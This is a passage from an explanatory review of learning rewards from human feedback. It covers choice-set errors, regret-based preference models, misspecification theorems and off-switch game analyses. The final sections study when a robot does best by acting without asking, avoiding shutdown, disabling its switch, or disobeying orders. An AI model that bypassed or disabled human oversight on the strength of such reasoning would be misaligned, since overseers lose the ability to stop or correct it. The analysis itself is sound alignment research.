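Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by whether the person had access to the best option in either set, and by whether the robot's assumed set was too small, too large, or partly overlapping with the real one. They tested 24 random cases of each class in grid worlds with lava, using simulated people who always picked the best demonstration they had. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one given the real choice set.

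| Class | Person had the best option | Robot's assumed set | Mean reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

Only B3 looks disastrous, and even there the median loss was zero. A few terrible cases, the worst losing 24.7, produced the high average.

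A rug example shows what goes wrong in B3. Furniture blocks the owner's way, so she can demonstrate only a path with five squares of rug or one with six. She dislikes rug, at −1 per square, and takes the path with five. The observer uses β = 1 and, before seeing her choice, considers her equally likely to dislike rug (−1 per square) or like it (+1 per square).

| Rug squares on the paths the robot thinks she had | What the demonstration suggests |
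|---|---|
| 5, 6 (correct) | She dislikes rug, 2.7 to 1 |
| 1, 3, 5 | She likes rug, 55 to 1 |
| 1, 3, 5, 6 | She likes rug, 16 to 1 |
| 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | She dislikes rug, 1.4 to 1 |

In the second row, her path is the worst in the robot's set, so the robot infers the opposite of the truth. Adding worse paths weakens that conclusion and eventually reverses it. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large choice set, which is more likely to include the poor options the person turned down.

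This advice can fail because a larger set can also include better options that the person never had, as happened with the peanuts. The experiments also don't show that assuming too large a set helps when the person does have the best option. The average gain in A2 was 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49 across 24 cases, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the errors in A1 and A2 cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns a loss into an equal gain. The proof requires each pair of sets to be as likely as its reverse, and there is no reason to expect real oversights to meet that condition. In a separate test, a simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean "finish". The robot also considered a path that avoided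 the lava without ending at the goal, and this difference led to a loss of 0.67.

If the person makes a choice outside the set the robot considers possible, the robot can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe default. In every class in the table, however, the person's choice is within that set, so the robot gets no such warning.

### Judging the result or the decision

Even when the choice set is known, as when someone compares two short clips, the formula can use the wrong quantity. Jeon and colleagues value each clip by the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also consider what a clip leads to.

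Suppose a van pays 1 for every step until it reaches its destination. One clip shows it driving two steps towards the destination, and another shows it driving two steps away. Both contain a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. Knox and colleagues replace the sum with *regret*, which measures how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes,

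regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the total future reward from acting perfectly from that point on. Driving towards the destination has zero regret. Driving away has a regret of 4, for two wasted steps and two more to undo them. A Boltzmann choice on negative regret therefore picks the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. They taught people the rewards as sums of money, including a $50 gain for reaching the destination and a $50 loss for hitting a sheep, and then asked them to choose between clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The regret model assigned people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for summed reward and 50 per cent for guessing. The gain in prediction is modest and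 comes from a single game, but people's choices clearly depended on where clips started and ended, even when the difference in summed reward was the same.

The regret model's advantage in reward inference was larger when data were scarce. It led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model with groups of about 18 to 90 judgements, but both models always did so with 180 or more. Knox and colleagues had gathered a second batch of comparisons only to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

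Part of the problem is that judgements based on summed reward can leave the goal undetermined. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes a reward of −1 to +1, so the van now does best by never arriving. But the totals for two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the predicted choices between them don't change. Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited judgements, those based on regret always identify the best behaviour, whereas those based on summed reward may not.

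The models also differ in how they handle luck. A gamble with equal chances of winning 11 or losing 10 is worth taking, but one with equal chances of winning 9 or losing 10 isn't. Someone who judges clips by summed reward, without error, ranks winning above not playing and not playing above losing in both cases, so their answers can't show which gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges by regret approves of the first gamble even when it loses and disapproves of the second even when it wins, because the general formula for regret uses each action's expected value instead of its outcome.

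The regret model requires the observer to work out perfect behaviour for every reward it considers, which Knox and colleagues could only approximate. It also assumes that people can recognise good decisions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) relaxes the second assumption by modelling people as judging a clip by its rewards plus what they *believe* its ending is worth. It shows that an observer can then recover the reward even from people with false beliefs about the environment.

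*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the observer assumes they judge by summed reward. The observer then mistakes how good each action is compared with the best one for the reward itself. In the van example, it would conclude that driving towards this destination is rewarding in its own right, which might work well until someone moves the destination.

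### Training people to fit the model

A designer can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game to try to push people's judgements towards one model or the other. They showed some people each clip's summed reward or regret, and taught others to calculate it. For a third group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

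| Method | Target | Judgements moved towards target | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure | Summed reward | Yes | Better |
| Show the figure | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Train people | Summed reward | Yes | Worse |
| Train people | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Train on one game, test on another | Summed reward | Yes | Better |
| Train on one game, test on another | Regret | No | Better |
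| Change the question | Summed reward | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Change the question | Regret | Not significantly | Better |

Showing people the figure is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate it would already know the reward. The other methods are usable in practice, but each group had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests use judgements rather than people as the unit of analysis.

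In the row where the inferred reward got worse, people had learned to follow the summed-reward model closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to that model's inability to identify the reward. Training people to follow a model is therefore little use if the model loses the information the observer needs. The researchers suspect that regret training didn't carry over to a second game because the calculation tired people out. In that game, untrained people already fitted the regret model better than people trained in summed reward fitted the summed-reward model.

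Changing the question also had an unintended effect in a version of the game with random outcomes. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where a clip happened to end up. Instead, the question moved their judgements significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, but not significantly towards the intended model.

The researchers aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences. The experiments can't show whether training people would achieve this when they have their own goals, because the game set the rewards. Most language model training uses single answers, for which the choice models in these experiments are largely the same, so the choice between them matters more for tasks with many steps.

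### Where the meaning comes from

Jeon and colleagues present their framework as a recipe for interpreting new kinds of feedback. The designer works out the options and what each one stands for, then applies the formula. The formula produces some conclusions that nobody wrote in by hand, such as the one about "Do not go into the water". But the designer still supplies the choice set and the grounding, and the early and late button presses show how much the formula's conclusions depend on them.

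Experiments have shown that people judge robots against their expectations. Jeon and colleagues therefore let blame stand for what the person had expected the robot to do, rather than reading praise as a high reward and blame as a low one. The grounding function expresses this meaning of blame, but researchers had to learn it from the experiments. The framework can accommodate Knox and colleagues' finding in the same way. If two clips start in the same place and outcomes are certain, letting each clip stand for itself plus the best possible continuation gives the regret model exactly. But a designer could not have known from the framework alone to do this before people had judged the clips.

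Designers sometimes interpret feedback in ways that aren't meant to describe how people choose. Metz and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice between the demonstrated path and random behaviour, though nobody giving a demonstration makes that choice, because this trained better robots than using other flawed paths as the alternative. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) treats many kinds of feedback as rankings instead. To fit the state of a room into the choice model, Jeon and colleagues had to alter the original method. That method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have left the room as it is, while theirs averages the rewards of those histories before taking the exponential. If a clean carpet could have come from two histories, with rewards of 4 and −4, its weight at β = 1 is about 55 under the first rule and 1 under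 the second.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines feedback as data plus an assertion, supplied by the designer, about how the data relate to the reward. A stricter assertion, such as "this demonstration is optimal" instead of "this demonstration is fairly good", rules out more rewards. This reduces the uncertainty that the observer can measure, but it may increase an error that the observer can't measure, because the assertion may be false. A choice set and a grounding are assertions of this kind. Other people can see and dispute them more easily when they are written down than when they are implicit in a training procedure, but only evidence about how people behave can show whether they are true.

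## How wrong does the inferred reward become when the human model is wrong?

Every human model is wrong to some degree. Researchers call the mismatch between the model and how a person chooses *misspecification*. A designer can tolerate this mismatch if a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward. Since 2022, two groups have published theorems on whether it does. One concluded that inferred rewards improve steadily as human models improve, and the other that even mild errors in the model can make them very inaccurate. Both sets of theorems can hold because the groups measure error differently and make different assumptions about what the observer already knows.

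### What the right model cannot reveal

Some uncertainty about the reward remains even when the human model is right. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data would single it out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which rewards no amount of data can separate. It considers people who choose perfectly, people who follow the Boltzmann model with optimal Q-values, and people who follow the maximum causal entropy model. It assumes the observer knows how actions lead to outcomes, how steeply the person discounts the future and, for the two noisy models, how noisy the person is.

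For both noisy models, two kinds of change to the reward leave behaviour exactly as it was. *Potential shaping* moves reward from one step to another:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a woman can go straight home, which is worth 0, or visit a café, which is worth 1, and then walk home from there, which is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, we can add 900 to the café visit and subtract 1,000 from the walk home. The walk comes one step later, so the 1,000 is discounted to 900, and the detour is still worth 1. Her choices are the same under both rewards, so we can't tell from any record of them which reward is hers.

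The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same. For example, a fair coin toss that gives a reward of 3 or −3 has the same average reward as one that gives 100 or −100. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward, because they don't affect the average.

Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies, as long as the outcomes' probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. The ambiguity is therefore harmless if the machine acts in the same environment as the person and uses the same discount factor. A perfect chooser's behaviour reveals less about the reward, because it shows which actions are best but not how the others compare. Unless there is only one situation with two actions, an observer therefore can't always rank two imperfect policies.

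The two rewards can lead to different behavior when the machine's discount factor or surroundings differ from the person's. A machine with γ = 0.91 values the café detour at 1 under the first reward and at 901 − 910 = −9 under the second, so it would go to the café under the first and straight home under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that any difference between the two discount factors, however small, creates such pairs of rewards wherever actions have consequences. The same is true of any difference in how actions lead to outcomes.

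A more realistic model of discounting doesn't remove the ambiguity, as the earlier example of a hyperbolic discounter choosing a course showed.

### A small error in the model, a large error in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, set this ambiguity aside by assuming that one reward fits the data best. They describe the reward by a parameter θ, which may be a single number or a list of numbers. The observer picks the θ that makes the person's choices most probable under the assumed model. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ.

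The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures the error in the human model. D is the average, over the person's choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. If a woman takes the route through the park five times in six and the model gives that choice a probability of 73 per cent, D is 0.029.

Their first theorem shows that a human model can be almost perfectly accurate and still lead to an inferred reward very different from the true one. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer records a single choice of exactly 1. Under the Boltzmann model, this suggests that the person likes high numbers. But suppose that people who like low numbers are also strongly attracted to a very narrow range of numbers ending at 1. The range is so narrow that they almost never pick from it, so the Boltzmann model still describes them almost perfectly.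 Yet their probability density is highest at 1, so when one of them picks 1, the observer infers the opposite of their preference.

Hong and colleagues prove that such a quirk exists for any assumed model and any set of recorded choices, if the actions are continuous. The divergence can be arbitrarily small. They claim that the resulting squared error is more than half of the maximum possible, but their argument supports only a quarter. If the inferred θ is in the middle of its range, the true θ is at most half the range away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum.

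They don't expect this to happen in practice, because the quirk would have to affect exactly the choices that were recorded, making those choices very unrepresentative of what the person usually does.

### When the error stays in proportion

The second theorem gives a guarantee under a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of a choice's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. Then

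expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D

In the published proof, one step treats choices made under the true reward as if they came from the inferred one. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound:

1. Score each θ by the average negative log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's choices. The true θ scores D above the lowest score that any model could achieve.
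2. The inferred θ has the lowest score under the assumed model, so it beats the true θ by at most D.
3. Because the curve bends at a rate of at least c, moving a distance e from its lowest point raises the score by at least c · e²/2. So c · e²/2 is at most D, and e² is at most 2D/c.

This version needs the condition only for the observer's model, which a designer can examine, and not for the person.

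Suppose the woman values the park 1 more than the high street and chooses with β = 1.61, but the observer assumes β = 1. The observer then infers a gap of 1.61 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.37. If the observer considers gaps from −3 to 3, c is 0.045 and the bound is 1.30, so the error is well within the guarantee. A wider range of gaps would make c smaller and the guarantee weaker, because once a choice is nearly certain, increasing the gap hardly changes its probability.

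The condition can fail in simple problems. In one of the paper's examples, going up in a small grid is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6. Seeing someone go up therefore supports two separate ranges of θ, with lower likelihood between them. An ordinary planner who can choose between two prizes produces this pattern, so the condition can fail even without an unusual bias.

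Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases. If the person has wrong beliefs about what actions do, then

D ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² · (belief error)

The belief error is the largest total difference between the believed and true probabilities for any action. With four actions, rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 2 × 4 × 1/0.01, or 800.

Suppose the person thinks that a move goes astray 29.5 per cent of the time when the truth is 30 per cent. The belief error is 0.01, so D is at most 8. This bound is too loose to be useful, because even a person who always makes the same move differs from a model of random choice among four moves by only 1.39. Bounding the error in the reward also requires multiplying by 2/c. The number of actions could be removed from the formula, since shifting every Q-value by at most some amount shifts their log-sum-exp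 by no more than that amount, but the belief error would still be multiplied by 200.

For a wrong discount factor, the formula replaces (1 − γ)² with the product of 1 − γ for the two discount factors, and the belief error with the difference between the factors. Confusing 0.9 with 0.91 gives an upper bound on D of about 8.9. These bounds guarantee that the error vanishes as the model approaches the truth, but they barely constrain the error for any model a designer is likely to have.

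### Tests on simulated and real players

The experiments are better evidence than the constants. Hong and colleagues built three 8-by-4 grids, each with lava, a goal and a nearer waypoint worth 1. The goal was worth 3, but the observer knew only that its value was between 1 and 4. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated that risk and headed for the distant goal too often, while others undervalued future rewards and settled for the waypoint. The observer assumed that people planned noisily but had neither bias.

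As the biases grew, the error in the inferred value rose less than proportionally to D, without sudden jumps. The theorem could not have predicted how mild the errors would be, because the formula for wrong beliefs has a multiplier of about 75,000 for these grids, which have five actions and a discount factor of 0.98.

They found the same pattern in versions of Lunar Lander where the unknown θ was the landing pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed sideways, and others were only partly trained.

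For a test with real people, the researchers recorded ten players and trained a program to imitate their pooled flights. The players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they didn't allow for gravity. The imitation program then stood in for the human, and the observer's model was a mixture of that program and a near-optimal pilot. The more of the imitation program the mixture contained, the more accurately the observer located the pad.

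This shows that a real pattern of mistakes needn't make the inferred reward disastrously wrong, but the test was easy. Each improved model contained more of the exact truth, whereas a researcher who adds one bias to a model may get another wrong. The observer also had to infer only one number. The researchers present the results as support for their condition, but they report no measurement of c.

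### Which mistakes can each model survive?

Skalse and Abate ask for a stricter guarantee that covers every possible reward. They call a human model robust to a certain kind of behaviour if every reward that explains the behaviour under the model is equivalent to the true one. The model must also be able to produce the behaviour, and must give an equivalent reward when the model is correct. Two rewards can count as equivalent either if they have the same optimal policies or if they rank all policies in the same order.

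Their theorems, which first appeared in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact conditions:

| Observer assumes | Behaviour that still reveals the optimal policies | Behaviour that still reveals the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | Only perfect choice | None, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann, with optimal Q-values | Every action has some chance, and the best is the most likely in every situation | Boltzmann with any β |
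| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum causal entropy with any amount of noise |

(The first row's last entry has the same exception as before, a single situation with two actions.)

An observer who uses the perfect-choice model assumes that the actions a person uses in each situation are exactly the best ones. If the person never uses one of the best actions, or sometimes uses a worse one, the observer gets the best actions wrong.

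The Boltzmann model can be much more wrong about the person if the machine only needs to find the best policy. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a person takes them 50, 10 and 40 per cent of the time. No β produces those percentages from those values, but a machine that assumes the Boltzmann model still infers that the first route is best. It also infers that the worst route is better than the middle one, so it will recommend the worst route if the first one closes.

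The observer can recover the full ranking only if it is wrong about nothing except β, and the person's β is the same in every situation. If a driver is steady on a familiar road and erratic at an icy junction, an observer that assumes a single β can still find the best turn at both. But it will underestimate how much the turn at the junction matters compared with the turn on the familiar road.

Many of the biases in earlier sections, such as those of the drivers at the yellow light and the walker at the stall, do not meet even the looser condition, because the person usually makes the wrong choice.

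Maximum causal entropy can also break the condition. Suppose one turn leads to a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and another leads to a single reward of 1.2. The second turn is better, but under maximum causal entropy with β = 1, the first has a soft value of 1.31, so the person takes it 53 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with optimal Q-values infers that the first turn is better.

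### Nearly right about the world

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions do. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in either would still lead to a similar inferred reward, but they left the question to later work. To answer it, they needed a way to measure how far apart two rewards are.

The ordinary distance between two reward functions is a misleading measure of how differently they make a machine behave. Doubling every reward can move the reward function a long way without changing any decision, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together even though they lead to opposite decisions. The distance used instead removes the two changes that don't affect behaviour, rescales what is left to length one, and takes half the ordinary distance between the results. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies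 the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. It also gives upper and lower bounds on how much a machine could lose by pursuing one reward instead of the other, as a share of the most it could lose.

Skalse and Abate use this distance to prove that the 2022 guess was wrong. However small the mistake about the discount factor or the outcomes of actions, it is impossible to guarantee a bound below 0.5 on the error in the inferred reward. The proof covers all three models and any other model whose predictions are unaffected by the same changes to the reward.

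A slippery grid illustrates the problem, which arises even if a step to the right slides diagonally only one time in a hundred. One walker gets 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. Another gets −1 for a straight step to the right but 199 for a diagonal slide to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. For the second walker, stepping right is worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1 on average, so both walkers behave identically. On dry ground, where nobody slides, the second walker would go left.

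An observer who wrongly thinks the ground is dry infers the same reward for both walkers. On dry ground, the walkers' true rewards are a distance of 1 apart, so the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

Judging the inferred reward on the slippery grid instead doesn't help. The observer assumes slides never happen, so it can give them any reward without changing how well it explains the walkers' behavior. If it gives −1,000 to a slide to the right and 1,000 to a slide to the left, a machine maximizing that reward on the slippery grid will avoid going right.

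Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small changes in behaviour. Under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, some people with opposite preferences behave almost identically. For example, with β = 1, a woman who values the park 0.01 more than the high street takes the park 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less does so 49.75 per cent of the time.

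### Why both results can hold

The two groups can disagree completely about the same mistake:

| True advantage of the park | Inferred advantage | Squared error (Hong and colleagues) | Distance (Skalse and Abate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 |

In the first row, the observer misjudges β and so gets the reward's scale wrong. This matters only if a machine must compare the reward with something else, such as another person's wishes. In the second row, the machine would send the woman the wrong way every morning, losing 0.01 each time. Under Skalse and Abate's distance, this is the worst possible error because nothing larger is at stake in the example.

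Excluding very small rewards doesn't rule out such cases, because potential shaping can make a reward function as large as we like without affecting behaviour. A designer would have to set a minimum for the part of the reward that does affect behaviour, which means assuming that the person isn't nearly indifferent to everything.

The groups also consider different ranges of reward functions. Hong and colleagues' observer inferred the value of one goal or the position of one landing pad, and a single number of that kind can't represent a walker who hates stepping right but loves sliding there. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover every reward function, including that walker's. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have, and hardly examine when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues also warn that someone who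 relied on their bound when the condition failed could get "catastrophically bad inference" without knowing it.

Designers can rule out some of the counterexamples by restricting the reward. If it depends only on the situation and the action, and not on where the action leads, the slippery-grid example can't arise. If only one transition in the whole task carries a reward, the café example can't arise. But ruling out these examples doesn't show that the inference is safe. The Boltzmann model still recovers the full ranking only if the person's false beliefs affect their behaviour in the same way as a different β would. The true reward also has to satisfy the restriction, or at least be very likely to.

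Chan and colleagues' simulations showed that the inferred reward can be severely wrong even without an adversary or an exotic reward. Their simulated people often had strong biases, so the result is consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that small errors in the human model did little harm.

A designer therefore has most reason for optimism when the reward has few unknown parts, the machine works in the same environment as the person, and the person's errors are small. In a reward function with millions of parameters, far more combinations of values could explain the behaviour equally well but lead to different actions in other environments. Neither group's theorems determine how often ordinary training would find one of the bad combinations.

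### Limiting the loss instead of modelling the errors

Another response is to stop assuming a particular pattern of error. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the designer only for a limit on how much each person loses by not acting perfectly. The observer keeps the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward that respects all of these limits. Earlier versions of this approach needed at least one person who acted perfectly, but this one does not.

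For each person, the observer works out d, the share of time they spend taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. The average reward is then r · d, the sum of each action's reward times its share. If a person's declared limit is ε, the observer keeps r only if

(best achievable average under r) − r · d ≤ ε

This model has no β and no exponential. The person's errors can be random or systematic, as long as the total reward lost through them stays within the limit.

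To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and add up to one. Suppose the park is worth r and the high street 1 − r, and a woman takes the park five times in six. If the designer assumes she loses at most 0.1 a morning on average, r must be between 0.44 and 0.8. A friend with the same tastes takes the park 19 times in 20 and is assumed to lose at most 0.038, so r must also be between 0.48 and 0.88. Together, the two bounds narrow r to between 0.48 and 0.8. Although neither person always takes the better route, a machine that always took the park would lose at most 0.04 a morning under any reward in that range.

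Kim and colleagues prove a general limit on how much perfect behaviour can lose under any remaining reward. For any weighted mixture of the people's behaviour, this loss is at most the sum of the mixture's differences from perfect behaviour plus its declared loss. For the friend alone, the limit is 0.1 + 0.038 = 0.138, well above the true figure of 0.04.

A second theorem can apply even if no one is close to perfect. It requires that, for each seriously wrong reward, someone would lose more under it than their declared limit allows. For that to hold, people must behave in different enough ways, and their limits must be nearly exact.

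They also construct datasets where the first limit is as close to zero as we like, but maximum entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators both stay wrong by a fixed amount. Likelihood methods tend to give a high reward to whatever people do often, even when it is a common mistake. In tests on grid worlds and on training language models, the new method did better than the alternatives they tested.

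Its weakness is that the declared limit on the human's loss can be too low. The earlier walker always stops at a stall worth 1 and never considers a shop worth either 0.5 or 4. If the shop is worth 4, the walker loses 3. A designer who correctly declares a limit of 3 keeps both values, but one who declares a limit of 1 rules out 4 after a single visit. Further demonstrations cannot restore the true value, because they can only remove rewards from the set, whereas the Boltzmann observer still gave it some probability.

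As with the satisficing derivation, a designer can rarely measure the loss without knowing the reward. A generous limit on the loss avoids excluding the true reward but leaves many others in the set. The set always includes complete indifference, under which no choice causes a loss, so Kim and colleagues need extra criteria for choosing among the remaining rewards. The method also assumes that the observer knows the outcomes of actions and the discount factor, so it does not guard against errors in either.

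## How does the assumed error rate affect whether a machine defers?

A machine that has estimated what a person wants can act on the estimate immediately or first give her a chance to stop it. If it aims only to maximise her reward, it will wait for her decision when it expects that decision to improve the outcome. This depends on the error rate assumed in its model of human choice.

### Act or ask?

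*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision as a game. A robot has a plan worth U to a person, and only she knows U. The robot can carry out the plan without letting her intervene, which earns U for both of them, or switch itself off, which earns 0. It can also announce the plan and wait for her to either allow the plan or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot gives the plan a probability of 0.8 of being worth 2 and 0.2 of being worth −4. Acting at once is worth 0.8 on average. A person who never errs would allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting for her is worth 1.6. A Boltzmann person allows the plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), which gives these figures:

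| β | Chance she allows the good plan | Chance she allows the bad plan | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 100% | 0% | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 12% | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 40% | 0.56 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.40 |

(Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define β as the reciprocal of this one, so their perfect chooser has a β of 0.)

The robot waits in the first two rows and acts in the last two. It switches at a β of about 0.26, where she would still allow the good plan 63 per cent of the time and stop the bad one 74 per cent of the time. The robot can therefore act without waiting for someone who is usually right.

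Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a person who makes no mistakes, and that it gains whenever it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the person, so it loses by waiting if she might err. In between, the more confident the robot is, the more reliable the person must be for it to wait. If it is 90 per cent sure that the plan is good, it waits only if β is above 0.67. The threshold rises to 1.94 at 99 per cent and 3.1 at 99.9 per cent.

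Ignoring a person can be the right decision. For example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot may have β wrong. If it assumes 0.1 when the true value is 0.5, it loses 0.27 on average and carries out every bad plan, although the person would have stopped 88 per cent of them. If it makes the opposite mistake, it loses 0.24, mainly because she blocks good plans. Ghosal and colleagues' advice to use a low β when in doubt is risky here, because a low β also gives the robot less reason to ask.

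### Errors that ignore the stakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the game to other patterns of error. The robot should act without asking if the expected gain from good plans that she would block is larger than the expected loss from bad plans that she would stop. At β = 0.1, those amounts are 0.8 × 2 × 0.45 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 4 × 0.60 = 0.48, so it acts. (The condition printed in the paper can never hold, because both of its terms are negative, but this version follows from the payoffs.)

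Their formula uses the average size of the gains and losses, so it assumes that a person is equally likely to err whether the stakes are small or large. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) makes the same assumption in an example where a robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading, Rob does better to book without asking.

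Rob would tolerate a much higher error rate from a Boltzmann person, because she errs mostly when the hotel is worth close to nothing to her and a mistake does little harm. With the same beliefs about the hotel, Rob would keep asking her until β fell to about 0.15, when she would answer wrongly about 8 per cent of the time. Whether a machine defers therefore depends on which mistakes it assumes people make as well as on the assumed error rate.

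Neth also distinguishes hearing a person's answer from deferring to it. With 2 per cent of answers misleading, Rob would be willing to hear Alice's answer if it were still free to act against it. If she refused, Rob would put the chance that she really wants the hotel at 16 per cent. It would book anyway, because booking gains 45 on average if she wants the hotel and loses 5 on average if she doesn't.

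Two other features of the original game favour asking. The person knows everything relevant, and her answer is the robot's only source of information about U. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the robot can know things that she doesn't, and it sometimes avoids shutdown even when she is perfectly rational, because refusing a good action for lack of information is as bad for the robot as refusing it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another way to learn what she wants might disable the switch, find out, and then decide what to do.

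### How a wrong model removes doubt

A robot that starts with enough doubt to ask may lose that doubt as it learns. This is harmless if its human model is right, because it becomes certain of the truth. If the model is wrong, Bayes' rule usually still makes it certain of some hypothesis. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) recounts Berk's 1966 result that the posterior settles on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the real behaviour, if there is only one such hypothesis. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Hong and colleagues also use to measure the error in a human model. As observations accumulate, the odds in favour of the closest hypothesis over any other grow exponentially, however poor its predictions are.

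Suppose the plan is in fact worth −4 to the person, but she often taps "allow" without reading and so approves it six times in ten. The robot assumes β = 0.5, so it expects her to approve 73 per cent of the time if the plan is good and 12 per cent if it is bad. Her actual rate of 60 per cent is closer to the first figure. If the robot has to ask on ten days and gets six approvals and four refusals, its odds that the plan is good rise from 4 to 1 to about 1,850 to 1. With β = 0.5 it has no reason to ask once the odds pass 6.6 to 1, so it stops asking and carries out a plan worth −4 to her every time. Assuming β = 0.1 would make the odds rise more slowly, but a robot with that β would not have chosen to ask in the first place.

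If the robot had been free to decide from the start, a single approval on the first day would have stopped it asking, and it would have received no more answers. Berk's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), later work extends the result to learners whose own actions affect what they see, as long as those actions settle into a stable pattern.

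A wrong likelihood doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves Berk's result for much richer models and shows that someone fitting a curve can wrongly assume normally distributed errors and still recover the right curve. The careless approvals are more harmful because they push the estimate in one direction.

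The robot can also remain uncertain after unlimited data. If two rewards predict the same behaviour from the person, their relative odds never change. The robot may then have a reason to ask in a new setting where the two rewards differ on whether a plan is good. But it will have no doubt left about the rewards that its model has wrongly ruled out.

### Obeying an order or inferring the wish behind it

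*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can either follow it or do something else. The robot treats each order as a Boltzmann choice, updates its beliefs about the reward, and takes the action that is best for the average reward under its posterior. If its models are right, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and it does better unless the person never errs, because it can check each order against all the earlier ones. The more erratic the person, the larger the eventual advantage and the longer it takes to appear. The advantage comes entirely from disobedience, and in the long run the robot follows an order only when it is the best one.

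A wrong β changes what this robot does, because β sets how much weight the robot gives the orders relative to its prior. It doesn't change what a simpler robot does if that robot ignores the prior and acts on the reward that makes the orders most probable. A wrong β then only multiplies every inferred reward by a constant, which leaves the best action the same.

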